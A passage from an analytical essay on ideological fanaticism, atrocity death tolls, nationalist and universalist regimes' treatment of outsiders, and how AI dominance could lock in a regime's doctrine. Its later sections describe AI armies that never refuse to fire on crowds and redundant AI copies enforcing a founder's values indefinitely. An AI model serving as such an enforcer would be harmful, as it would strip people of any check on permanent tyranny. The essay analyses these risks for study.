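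Deciding what counts as fanatical also takes a lot of judgment, as Althaus and colleagues acknowledge. One of their eight fanatical events is the Dungan Revolt, fought between Muslims and the Qing state in north-western China from 1862. Its death toll is especially uncertain, and some historians trace the revolt largely to local feuds. Motives are just as hard to separate in Indonesia, where the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million alleged communists in 1965 and 1966. The killings were partly fanatical anti-communism and partly General Suharto's way of destroying the strongest organisation that stood between him and power. Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them perhaps because he feared them.

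Some independent evidence supports the view that beliefs matter. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) used data from 1800 to 2020 and found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But his model assumes that killers want territory, and that identity changes how much they care about the people in their way.

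Conquerors can also kill enormous numbers of people without hating them. One reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil, so eliminating fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan. The reply was that stopping Hitler would still be quite valuable, and that the worst future risks come more from fanatical and malevolent people than from pure conquerors. The second point seems right, since a conqueror who has what he wants no longer needs to harm people. But the data begin in 1800, so we can't use them to estimate how common mass killers like the Mongols were before then.

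### Counting only intended deaths

These figures leave out famines that nobody intended. The most obvious objection is that counting only deliberate killings will naturally turn up fanatics, but people also kill deliberately out of greed, for strategic reasons or for personal glory, and two of the ten worst events had main causes other than fanaticism. Althaus and colleagues also leave out accidents because they expect them to matter less than rulers' values as technology matures, since a ruler who could easily feed everyone would let people starve only if he chose to.

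By rough arithmetic, fanatics would still account for more than half of the deaths if we added the famines. Famines in British India killed 25 to 30 million people, and Mao's Great Leap Forward, a disastrous attempt to industrialise quickly, killed about 30 million. If we add 28 million Indian deaths as non-fanatical and 30 million Chinese deaths as fanatical, fanatics account for 204 million of 311 million deaths, or 66%. Their share falls to 56% if we treat the Great Leap as an honest mistake and count its deaths as non-fanatical. It falls to 52% if we also add the Chinese famine of 1907, whose often-quoted toll of 25 million is doubtful.

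So the objection weakens the thesis without overturning it. It weakens the claim about democracies more, because the Indian famines raise the democratic share of deaths from under 3% to about 11% if we count Britain as a democracy in this period.

Althaus and colleagues do not apply their rule uniformly, mainly because nineteenth-century records are poor. They include deaths from hunger and disease for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo, and estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars. They include the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse.

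The line between killing people and letting them die is especially hard to draw in Cambodia. Counting only violent deaths would include about 800,000 people and leave out about a million others. Yet the Khmer Rouge exported rice while the people who grew it were starving. Leaders who do this may not want anyone to die, but they clearly place very little value on their subjects' lives. Such indifference would kill fewer people if AI made food almost free, but it would still be dangerous whenever keeping people alive got in the way of something the ruler wanted.

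Death counts also omit much of what people suffer under the harshest regimes. According to Althaus and colleagues, North Korea has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far fewer than Stalin or Mao caused. But nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished, and the government runs a network of prison camps where torture is routine. South Koreans, who shared the same history until the mid-twentieth century, are more than 20 times richer and much freer.

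### Who wants eternal punishment?

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many people want others to suffer for its own sake, which death tolls don't show. They analysed the answers of 1,084 who passed attention checks and met some other conditions. One statement in the survey was that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

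People counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The table shows how many people met all three conditions for the statement about hell and for two similar ones.

| | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
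|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a sadism scale and to agree with statements typical of fanatics, for example that some sources of knowledge are always correct and nobody should doubt them. The correlations were modest, around 0.25 to 0.37.

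The data have serious problems, most of which Althaus and colleagues point out. Many respondents were inconsistent. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and only 10.5% also said that at least 1% of people deserved it. Some may have clicked through quickly to earn money, or used the question to express disapproval of evil. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the filters, and many of the answers were inconsistent even among those who did. A stricter filter, which left 748 people, gave similar but somewhat less punitive results.

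Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. One company recruited the British and American participants and another recruited the rest, so some of the gap may come from who signs up with each company. The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people were split evenly, each country would have about 180, and a result of 20% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

China is mostly non-religious, yet it scored above devout Pakistan. If this difference is real, people can want eternal punishment without believing in hell, and a regime isn't safe merely because it is secular. But Pakistan's data are the least reliable of the six, and the gap depends mostly on the two extra conditions. Agreement with the statement about hell alone ranged only from 51% to 57% across China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can also discourage people from creating eternal punishment themselves,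 because Christianity and Islam both reserve the judgment of souls for God. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell.

These figures describe the general public, and dictators are not typical members of it. The struggle for power may favour cruel people. Althaus and colleagues think that the leaders of fanatical movements have almost always been unusually narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. A career in a party bureaucracy might instead favour people who can control their anger.

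The number of people who share power also matters. Suppose that each potential ruler has a 10% chance of wanting eternal punishment. If seven people decide by majority vote, and their views are independent, the chance that at least four want it is only about 0.3%, compared with 10% for a single dictator. Members of a real committee influence and promote one another, so the true difference would be smaller, and it would largely disappear if they all believed the same fanatical doctrine. Still, a committee is a good defence against cruel wishes that are rare and personal.

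### Without rivals to fear

AI dominance should remove most of the need to kill to keep power. A government that can find every guerrilla has no reason to destroy the village that feeds them, and it could imprison its opponents or ignore them. But killing them would also be easier, because an army of intent-aligned AI would not refuse to fire on crowds, as soldiers sometimes do.

Suppose that killing a group of opponents today would raise a dictator's chance of staying in power by 10 percentage points, but the risk of a mutiny would lower it by 12, so he leaves them alone. With loyal machines, the risk of mutiny would be zero, and the gain might shrink to a tenth of a point. A dictator who cared only about power would then kill them for that small gain, but one who placed even a modest value on their lives would not. So security would make killing for power much rarer among rulers who have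 some concern for other people, but might not reduce it at all among rulers who have none.

Rulers may also feel less safe than they are. Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot when no organised opposition was left. AI advisers could help by truthfully telling a suspicious dictator that most of his colleagues are loyal. That would have saved many of the prisoners at Tuol Sleng, if Pol Pot had been willing to believe it. Cambodia's ethnic Vietnamese would still have been killed, because Khmer Rouge doctrine defined them all as enemies, whatever the evidence about individuals.

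The period just before AI dominance might be more violent than dominance. A dictator whose machines can nearly replace his officers no longer has much reason to keep them happy, but they can still overthrow him. He may decide to purge them before they act, and they may expect the purge.

A revolutionary regime with AI dominance would still want to remake society, and would face far fewer limits in doing so. The Khmer Rouge needed workers to grow rice and loyal party members to guard them, and they lost power when Vietnam invaded. A regime with AI dominance would need neither workers nor guards, and would not be vulnerable to invasion. Some revolutionaries might then have no reason to kill, because AI could give them the abundance they had hoped to get from forced labour. But for the Nazis, getting rid of the Jews was itself part of the goal, and no amount of wealth would have changed that.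 Fanatics who treat doubt as a crime are also unlikely to reconsider their goals.

The evidence is weakest about rulers who want suffering for its own sake, and AI dominance would free them the most. Torturers have always needed other people's help, and their victims eventually died. Machines would remove the need for helpers who might object, and advanced technology might keep the victims alive. A ruler who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer forever has a reason never to let them die, whereas a regime that wants to exterminate its enemies stops when none are left.

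## How nationalist and universalist regimes treat foreign populations

A state with AI dominance would rule mostly foreigners. China has about 1.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, so if a Chinese government ruled the whole world, five in six of its subjects would be foreigners. For Russia or Iran, the share would be at least 98%. A regime's record at home therefore covers only a small share of the people it would rule. Its treatment of the rest would depend largely on whether its rulers value the welfare of foreigners.

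### Who can join

Regimes differ in whether an outsider can become one of the people the regime claims to serve. Under an ethnonationalist regime he can't, because membership depends on descent. In 1940, a Pole who learned German and admired Hitler was still a Pole to the Nazi regime. A universalist regime admits anyone who adopts its beliefs or submits to its rule. Communist regimes and many religious ones are universalist in this sense, since a person of any ancestry can join the party or convert.

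An ethnonationalist regime has little use for outsiders except as labour. It may expel or kill them if it wants their land, or ignore them if it doesn't. Bhutan's monarchy drove out around 100,000 Nepali speakers in the early 1990s, perhaps a sixth of the population, but showed no interest in ruling anyone abroad. A universalist regime is more likely to care about foreigners, but also more likely to want to convert them, wherever they live. People who convert may do fairly well, but those who refuse are in more danger because the rulers think they are rejecting the truth.

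Neither nationalist nor universalist regimes have to be fanatical. The Gulf monarchies, for example, mostly restrict citizenship by descent but don't want to exterminate their migrant workers. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats ethnonationalism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism as versions of a single pattern, in which almost anyone can become an enemy. ISIS, for example, killed other Muslims for insufficient piety. If this is right, the content of a doctrine matters less than how fanatically the rulers hold it. The content still matters to people who are willing to convert, because an ethnonationalist regime won't accept them as converts.

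### The German plan for Eastern Europe

Generalplan Ost (General Plan East) was a series of plans that Nazi officials drafted in 1941 and 1942 to resettle Eastern Europe with Germans. *22 June 1941* (Tooze 2026) describes the version that the agronomist Konrad Meyer finished in May 1942 and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, approved in July. Meyer did not mention the Jews, whose removal he took for granted. The table gives figures for the region's other peoples, combined from several drafts.

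| | Share the planners intended to remove |
|---|---|
| Lithuanians | 85% |
| Poles | 80–85% |
| Belarusians | 75% |
| Ukrainians | about 65% |
| Czechs | 50% |
| Latvians | 50% |
| Estonians | almost 50% |

The planners also wanted to empty the region around Leningrad. Their lowest total for removals was 31 million people, not counting Jews. Tooze considers 45 million more realistic because the population would have grown while they carried out the plan. *Generalplan Ost*, a summary by Israel's Holocaust memorial, Yad Vashem, gives western Siberia as the destination. Tooze thinks the planners never settled where these people would go, but that removing so many would certainly have meant mass death. The planners intended to move in about 10 million Germans over 20 to 30 years.

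The Nazis admitted some outsiders, but only those they judged racially suitable. Of the 8.53 million Poles in the territory Germany had annexed, officials put about 1 million on a list of people fit to become German, sorted into four classes by how quickly they could be assimilated. The rest became "dependants" of the Reich with few rights.

The SS removed far fewer people than it wanted to, because the army needed the trains and Germany needed Polish workers. An early plan called for deporting 4.4 million people from annexed Poland, but by the end of 1940 the SS had moved only 305,000.

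A trial run in the Polish region of Zamość, which began in November 1942, failed too. The SS took children from their parents, assigned them at random to people over 60, and sent these groups to villages whose Jewish inhabitants the Germans had gassed. It sent the Poles it considered most dangerous to Auschwitz and Majdanek. Armed resistance tied down thousands of police and soldiers, tens of thousands of Poles escaped to the forests, and the SS abandoned the trial in the summer of 1943.

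AI dominance would remove these obstacles, but it would also weaken the economic case for such a plan. Meyer wanted German farmers to have more land, and the planners aimed for 80 people per square kilometre, compared with 133 in Germany in 1939. A country with AI-run farms and factories could be rich without Ukraine. But the Nazis also wanted the East to be racially German for its own sake.

### Japan's empire in Asia

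Japan's leaders told other Asians that they were freeing them from European rule, but Japanese law separated people by descent. *Migrants, Subjects, Citizens* (Morris-Suzuki, 2008) explains that Koreans became Japanese nationals when Japan annexed Korea in 1910, whether they wanted to or not, but that each colony had its own family registers and nobody could move their registration from Korea to Japan proper. One exception was marriage, because a wife took her husband's registration. A Korean who settled in Tokyo and spoke perfect Japanese was still legally distinct from his neighbours. In 1918, a government committee considered giving colonial subjects the vote in Japanese elections but decided it was too early.

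Japan nevertheless expected Koreans to become Japanese in other ways. In the late 1930s, the colonial government banned pupils from speaking Korean at school, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Japanese Imperialism and Colonialism*, and in 1940 it began encouraging Koreans to replace their names with Japanese ones. When Japan ran short of soldiers, it conscripted Koreans and promised them more rights. Koreans therefore suffered forced assimilation, as people often do under universalist rule, without getting full membership in return.

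Java, which Japan occupied from 1942 to 1945, suffered far more deaths. *Missing millions* (Van der Eng 2024) reports that the Japanese forced at least 2.6 million Javanese into labor and that at least 200,000 of them died. Famine killed many more people. A recent analysis of wartime records puts excess deaths at 0.7 million in 1944 and 1.2 million in 1945, together about 4% of the island's population. Historians disagree about these figures. The historian Shigeru Sato considers the underlying statistics unreliable and denies that Java had a catastrophic famine.

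If the estimates are roughly right, Japanese rule caused nearly two million deaths on Java, although its officials had no plan to exterminate the Javanese. They wanted food and labour for the war and cared little about the people who supplied them. AI dominance would remove such a regime's need for foreign labour without making it care more about foreign populations.

### Early Islamic and Soviet rule

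The Arab armies that conquered Syria, Egypt and Persia in the seventh century brought a religion open to anyone, but they didn't force most of their new subjects to convert. Jews and Christians, and in practice Zoroastrians, became *dhimmis*, or protected people. They could keep their faith and property if they paid a special tax, the *jizya*, and accepted a lower status. The pagans of Arabia generally had to convert or fight, and under classical Islamic law a Muslim who left the faith could face death.

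Conversion was slow, and Egypt probably stayed mostly Christian for at least two centuries. One reason was that converts were supposed to stop paying the jizya, so each conversion cost the treasury money. Around the year 700, al-Hajjaj, the governor of Iraq, sent converted peasants back to their villages and kept taxing them. Non-Arab converts also ranked below Arabs, and for much of the first century of Islamic rule they usually had to become clients of an Arab tribe.

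Muslim rulers tolerated dhimmis, their non-Muslim subjects, partly because they needed the taxes. Suppose a dhimmi pays 4 dinars a year in tax, and a ruler would give up only 3 dinars a year to see him convert. The ruler then leaves him alone. If AI makes the ruler so rich that he no longer cares about 4 dinars, he has a reason to start pressuring the dhimmi to convert. But a ruler who tolerates dhimmis because the Quran forbids compulsion in religion would have no reason to change his policy.

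Soviet rule in Eastern Europe was harsher towards people who refused to submit. Stalin's police shot about 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners in 1940, and deported hundreds of thousands of people from the Baltic states and western Ukraine over the next decade or so. Yet local people could join the ruling party, and Stalin himself was Georgian. After the war, Polish communists governed Poland and Hungarian communists governed Hungary, in their own languages, as long as they obeyed Moscow.

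Poland allows a fairly direct comparison because both Germany and the Soviet Union dominated it. German planners wanted to remove at least 80% of Poles. Under governments that answered to Moscow, Poland's population grew from about 24 million in 1946 to 38 million in 1989. This compares a plan with an outcome, and the Nazis might have scaled theirs down, but in less than six years they killed about three million Polish Jews and nearly two million other Poles. Soviet domination deprived Poles of their freedom and left them much poorer than West Germans, but the great majority could live ordinary lives if they conformed.

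### When joining did not help

Stalin's police also killed people because of their nationality, which is hard to explain if anyone could join the Soviet project. They arrested over 1.5 million people in sixteen months of 1937 and 1938, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, which adapts work by the historian Nicolas Werth. They made some of these arrests in "national operations" against peoples with ties to foreign countries, including Poles, Germans, Finns and Greeks. The police sentenced about 340,000 people in these operations and shot nearly 250,000 of them. In the Polish operation, they shot 111,000 out of 140,000, or almost 80%. The order supposedly targeted Polish spies, but officers commonly took it to mean all Poles.

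During the Second World War, Stalin deported whole peoples to Siberia and Central Asia. The police removed nearly half a million Chechens and Ingush in about a week in February 1944, and the Crimean Tatars that May. They made no exception for Communist Party members. Chechen and Tatar soldiers who had fought the Germans had to follow their families into exile. The government punished these party members and soldiers for their descent, even though they had accepted Soviet rule.

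The historian Terry Martin thinks Soviet leaders deported ethnic minorities mainly because they feared foreign governments, and only secondarily out of ethnic hatred. They had at first favoured border peoples, hoping to attract their relatives abroad, but came to see them as potential traitors as war approached. If Martin is right, a communist state with no foreign rivals would have less reason to deport minorities. Khrushchev's government let the Chechens and Ingush go home in 1957, as one might expect once the fear had passed, but it did not let the Crimean Tatars return to Crimea.

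Universalist regimes had turned on their own converts long before Stalin. In 1492, Spain's monarchs ordered Jews to convert or leave, and within a few decades the crown had forced Muslims to convert too. Many Spanish institutions then shut out the descendants of converts under "purity of blood" rules. Between 1609 and 1614, the crown expelled around 300,000 Moriscos, the baptised descendants of Muslims. Persecution of converts may be a common result of forced conversion, because a ruler who forces people to convert has good reason to doubt their sincerity, and ancestry is an easy way to decide whom to suspect.

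AI might help rulers tell sincere converts from people who are pretending. Rulers would then have less reason to judge people by ancestry, but they could also expose the pretenders. Many Eastern Europeans got through forty years of communism by repeating slogans they didn't believe, which would not protect people from rulers with such AI. The Khmer Rouge also professed a universalist doctrine, yet they persecuted Cambodia's ethnic Vietnamese. A doctrine that lets anyone join is therefore only weak evidence that converts will be safe, and a regime's treatment of people who have joined is better evidence.

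### Exclusion across many countries

Most cross-national research covers groups that a government excludes within its own country, so it is only indirect evidence of how a regime would treat foreigners. Andreas Wimmer, Lars-Erik Cederman and Brian Min recorded which ethnic groups shared power in governments around the world from 1946 to 2005. They found that ethnic rebellions were more likely in countries that excluded a larger share of the population from power because of ethnicity. AI dominance would remove the threat of rebellion, which gives rulers a reason to share power.

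In a 2015 book, the political scientist Scott Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan, where crises led to genocide, with Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, where governments faced serious conflicts but did not commit genocide. He attributes much of the difference to how earlier leaders had defined the nation. Rwanda's leaders after independence treated the state as belonging to the Hutu majority. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the first president of Ivory Coast, presented his country as a home for many peoples who would settle their differences by talking. He was an autocrat who ruled for 33 years, so autocrats can define a nation inclusively. But Straus compared only five countries, and they differed in other ways too.

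Zeynep Bulutgil found that wars over territory made ethnic cleansing more likely in twentieth-century Europe. It was less likely where class or religion also divided people politically, because members of different ethnic groups had interests in common. AI dominance would probably prevent most wars over territory. But an autocracy that banned independent unions, churches and parties would weaken the alliances between ethnic groups that Bulutgil thinks protect minorities.

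### China in Xinjiang and Tibet

China's government defines the nation broadly. *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a "community for the Chinese nation" that includes the Han and 55 minority ethnic groups. On this view, Uyghurs and Tibetans are already Chinese. In March 2026, China's parliament passed a law requiring state bodies, schools and companies to promote a sense of this community. The vote was 2,756 to three, according to JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights*.

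In the National People's Congress' *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), Zhu Yafeng of Xinjiang University argues that China's ethnic unity law promotes a common language while preserving each group's cultural roots. The European Parliament's *Resolution on the new Chinese law on 'ethnic unity and progress'* instead condemns the law as repressive assimilation, because it puts Mandarin first in education, public life and the media, and departs from a 1984 law on regional autonomy. The International Campaign for Tibet (2026), an advocacy group, argues that the law legitimises forcing Tibetans to assimilate into a nation defined by the Communist Party. Dawn's *China passes new ethnic minority law, prioritises Mandarin language* (2026) reports a fear that the law will let the authorities label people who challenge "unity" as separatists and punish them.

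The Chinese government's conduct is better evidence than the wording of the law. From 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims, mostly without trial. They also enforced birth limits much more strictly, in some cases by sterilising women, and the region's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. The government says the camps were training centres opened in response to terrorism, and that everyone had left them by the end of 2019.

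UN experts said in 2023 that about a million children in Tibet were in boarding schools that taught mainly in Mandarin. The Chinese government says that attendance is voluntary and that the schools serve a scattered population. It also points to Tibet's life expectancy, which by official figures has doubled since 1951 to more than 70 years.

Most of China's treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans looks like forced conversion. The government wants them to speak Mandarin and be loyal to the party, and those who do can have careers, though seldom at the very top. The fall in Uyghur births fits less well, because a government that only wanted loyal Uyghurs would not need fewer of them.

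Foreigners, however, can hardly ever become Chinese citizens. Citizenship passes mainly by descent, and the 2010 census counted only about 1,400 naturalised citizens in a population of 1.3 billion. Officials also appeal to people of Chinese ancestry abroad as members of the national family, even if they hold foreign passports. So China comes close to ethnonationalism in deciding which outsiders can join, although it insists that minorities inside its borders belong to the nation.

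We can't tell from China's treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans how a dominant China would treat foreigners. It might try to assimilate Indians and Brazilians as it is assimilating Uyghurs. It might leave them alone as long as they obeyed, since Chinese leaders after Mao largely gave up trying to spread communism abroad. Or it might neglect them. The party considers Xinjiang and Tibet Chinese territory and fears losing them, so its treatment of people there is a better guide to how it would treat people who resisted its rule than to how it would treat everyone else.

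### If nearly everyone were culturally Han

Some people who discuss AI strategy argue that China's treatment of minorities, however terrible for them, matters little to the long-term future. They assume that nearly everyone in a future under Chinese control would be culturally Han, either because minorities had assimilated or because few space settlers or digital minds came from minority cultures. If trillions of people were living well, the suffering of millions in the twenty-first century would be a very small part of the total.

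Bad treatment of non-Han people would have little effect on the average value of a life under Chinese rule if the culturally Han population came to vastly outnumber everyone else. Han Chinese now make up about 16% of humanity. If, to use invented numbers, their lives under Chinese rule were worth 60 and everyone else's were worth −10, the average life would be worth 0.16 × 60 − 0.84 × 10 = 1.2. If the culturally Han population then grew to a trillion while the number of other people stayed at 7 billion, the average would rise to about 59.5.

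But this argument assumes that nearly everyone outside China would assimilate or leave few descendants. If other populations grew as fast as the Han, they would still make up 84% of the trillions of future people. To prevent that, the government would have to make billions of foreigners culturally Han or limit their share of population growth. Assimilating Xinjiang's roughly 12 million Uyghurs has involved mass detention, and the world has more than 500 times as many non-Han people. Many might adopt Chinese culture willingly if it brought wealth and status, as people have often adopted the culture of a dominant power. Those who refused might suffer as Uyghurs have, and the argument doesn't account for that suffering.

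It also assumes that only ethnic minorities are persecuted. Trillions of people on distant worlds would develop new languages, religions and loyalties, even if their ancestors had all been culturally Han, and the rulers might see some of these as threats. The party banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, in 1999, and the authorities jailed its followers in large numbers, although most were Han.

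## How doctrine makes a regime's values hard to change

The Chinese Communist Party, which banned Falun Gong, has also ended persecutions. In January 1979, it lifted the labels "landlord" and "rich peasant" from nearly everyone who still carried them. The labels had kept millions of people and their children out of good schools and jobs since about 1950. Even a cruel regime with AI dominance might improve within a generation or two if its rulers can give up the beliefs behind such persecutions. Otherwise, the beliefs they start with could last as long as their power does.

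### What has changed past regimes

Rulers seldom change their aims without a push. The table lists four common pushes and ways AI might stop each from working.

| What changed the regime | Example | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's death | Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | AI that goes on enforcing the leader's wishes, or imitates him |
| Disloyal officials | Iran's army declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the monarchy fell that day | AI soldiers and officials that cannot desert |
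| Outside competition | Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in 1988, after years of vowing to fight until victory | A lead that no rival can close |
| Reinterpretation | Deng Xiaoping used Mao's own words to abandon Mao's policies | AI that keeps giving the founder's interpretation |

Franco had tried to bind his successors. In 1958, he declared the principles of his movement "permanent and unalterable", and Juan Carlos, the prince he chose to succeed him, swore to uphold them. A year after Franco died, his own parliament voted 425 to 59 for the reform that brought free elections. The king's advisers had argued that the oath allowed this, because the principles were themselves part of a law and Spain had a procedure for changing laws of that kind.

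AI might let a ruler overrule his successors after his death. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work could preserve a detailed set of values exactly. They think institutions run by such AI could pursue those values competently for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government writes a constitution and trains an AI that understands it and aims to enforce it. It puts this AI in charge of the country, or builds its police and military robots to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AI. The government stores copies of the AI in several places in case someone destroys one. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not changed.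 MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

A regime can preserve its doctrine much more reliably by copying an AI than by choosing heirs. If each new leader has a 90% chance of keeping to the founder's doctrine, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for fifty it is about 0.5%. A government with eleven copies of its AI could compare them once a year and restore any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, this fails only when at least six are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about 462 × 0.01⁶, or one in two billion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would be no protection against a disloyal engineer who could tamper with all eleven.

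The ruler might also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Alternatively, advanced medicine could keep a human ruler alive for centuries.

Citizens could change as well as officials. If a government can choose the preferences of the AI systems it creates, and eventually those of children, later generations may sincerely support it. MacAskill therefore thinks such a dictatorship might not need to be totalitarian, because it would not have to spy on people who are certain never to rebel. A visitor might find a contented population and no secret police, but could not tell what the same people would have wanted if the government had not chosen their preferences.

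A locked-in regime can still change. For lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman require only a sharp fall in uncertainty about how things will turn out in the long run, so a government that permanently handed all decisions to a council of clerics would qualify, even if the clerics sometimes changed their rulings.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would work as smoothly as the argument suggests. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its designers intend. An original model might also be a poor judge of successors much smarter than itself. The ruler must also want to bind the future, and many rulers don't.

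### The parts of a theocracy

Religious governments have wanted to make their values hard to change for centuries. A theocracy usually has a text that nobody may change and an interpreter with authority to decide what it means. It also needs an enforcer and a rule for replacing the interpreter when he dies. Iran put all of these into its constitution, which took effect in December 1979 and took its present form in July 1989, according to ICL's *Iran > Constitution*.

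Article 4 of Iran's constitution requires all laws to rest on "Islamic criteria". In the translation published by the Foundation for Iranian Studies, this principle applies "absolutely and generally" to the constitution's other articles too, so it outranks them. Article 4 does not list the criteria but leaves them to the clerics on the Guardian Council.

The council has six clerics, whom the Supreme Leader appoints, and six lawyers. Parliament elects the lawyers from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints. UN Women's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Iran 1979, as amended to 1989* requires parliament to send the council every bill and gives the council ten days to return any that conflict with Islam or the constitution. Four of the six clerics are enough to reject a bill as un-Islamic. The council also interprets the constitution, by a three-quarters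 majority of nine votes out of twelve, so at least three clerics have to agree.

In 1991, the council used this power to enlarge its own role. The constitution gives it "supervision" of elections, and the council ruled that this includes deciding who may stand. It has since rejected thousands of candidates, though the wording of the constitutional article has not changed.

The Supreme Leader commands the main enforcers, including the army and the Revolutionary Guards. An elected body of clerics, the Assembly of Experts, chooses him and can dismiss him. But the Guardian Council, whose clerics the Leader appoints, decides who may run for the Assembly. In 2016, the council even barred a grandson of Ayatollah Khomeini, the republic's founder. In Weeks's terms, Iran's insiders can formally remove their leader, but he has much influence over who the insiders are.

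Iran's first constitution contained no procedure for amending it. Article 177, added in 1989, provides one that requires the approval of both the Leader and the voters. It also forbids amending the Islamic basis of the laws, rule by a leading cleric, and the official religion, among other provisions. Article 12 had already declared the official religion, Ja'fari Shi'ism, "unalterable", in the translation on Janda's Home Page.

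Iran's constitution protects the government's democratic character from amendment just as it protects its Islamic character, yet the Guardian Council has still kept the system's opponents off the ballot. Such clauses also exist outside theocracies. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or human dignity. The effect of these clauses depends on who decides whether someone has broken them.

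### Khomeini's ruling of 1988

Iran's parliament passed several laws in the 1980s to redistribute land and protect workers. The Guardian Council kept rejecting them, largely because it thought they violated Islamic rules on property and contracts. In December 1987, Khomeini ruled that the government could impose conditions on employers who used public services such as electricity. Ali Khamenei, then president, told worshippers at Friday prayers that Khomeini meant conditions within the limits of Islamic law.

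Khomeini corrected him in a public letter on 6 January 1988. He wrote that government was one of the primary ordinances of Islam and took precedence over secondary ones, even prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. The state could demolish a mosque to build a road. It could cancel contracts it had made under religious law, or stop people from going to Mecca, if the interests of Islam and the country required it.

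A month later, he created the Expediency Council to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council according to the interests of the state. In 1990, it approved a labour law that the Guardian Council had blocked. The wording of Article 4 had not changed, but a law could now take effect even if the clerics who judge laws under that article thought it un-Islamic.

Iranian governments have used this kind of flexibility to reverse their policy on family size twice, though the scriptures stayed the same. Iran encouraged large families after the revolution, but at the end of the 1980s it began one of the world's most successful birth control programmes. The average number of children per woman fell from over six in the mid-1980s to about two by 2000. In 2012, Khamenei, by then Supreme Leader, said it had been a mistake to continue the programme for so long, and the government cut it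 back.

This flexibility has hardly extended to who rules. If preserving the Islamic state comes before prayer, rulers can set aside religious law whenever it threatens the state, but they never have to give up the state for the sake of religious law. Although the ruling made the doctrine easier to change, it may have made the regime harder to remove.

It was also a response to scarcity. In early 1988, Iran was in its eighth year of war and could not sustain an economy run strictly by the Guardian Council's reading of Islamic contracts. That July, Khomeini accepted a ceasefire, which he compared to drinking poison. A theocracy with AI dominance would be far richer and would not risk losing a war, so it could apply its doctrine in full, including parts that would have ruined any past government that enforced them.

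### Iran after Ali Khamenei

Ali Khamenei led Iran until American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. Eight days later, the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026). In late 2026 Mojtaba was still formally Supreme Leader, but he had not appeared in public since taking office.

The choice favoured continuity of doctrine. Reuters' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* (2026) quotes a member of the Assembly as saying it had followed the elder Khamenei's advice to pick someone "hated by the enemy". Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP profile from June, counted a dozen written messages in which the new Leader had kept to his father's confrontational line. So a foreign attack that killed the country's highest interpreter of doctrine did not, at first, change its official beliefs.

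It may have changed who applies them. Mojtaba Khamenei is a mid-ranking cleric who had never held a government post, and Reuters attributes much of his influence to his ties with the Revolutionary Guards. His father also lacked the highest clerical rank when the Assembly chose him in 1989, and that year's amendments removed the requirement. By July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026), a group of military, clerical and civilian figures was making the decisions. ABP Live reports that the president had complained of difficulty communicating with the Leader.

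If Guards officers now decide what the doctrine requires, the people who enforce it have taken over interpreting it, but every unalterable clause is still in place. They might be more pragmatic than the clerics or more aggressive, but a few months of wartime government is too little evidence to tell.

### The Taliban and Saudi Arabia

The Taliban have a simpler system. After they retook Kabul in August 2021, they set aside the republic's constitution, and their leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, ruled largely by decree from Kandahar. The Taliban follow the Quran and the Hanafi school of Islamic law, which Muslims in Turkey and much of South Asia also follow. But no council or parliament could overrule Akhundzada's reading of either.

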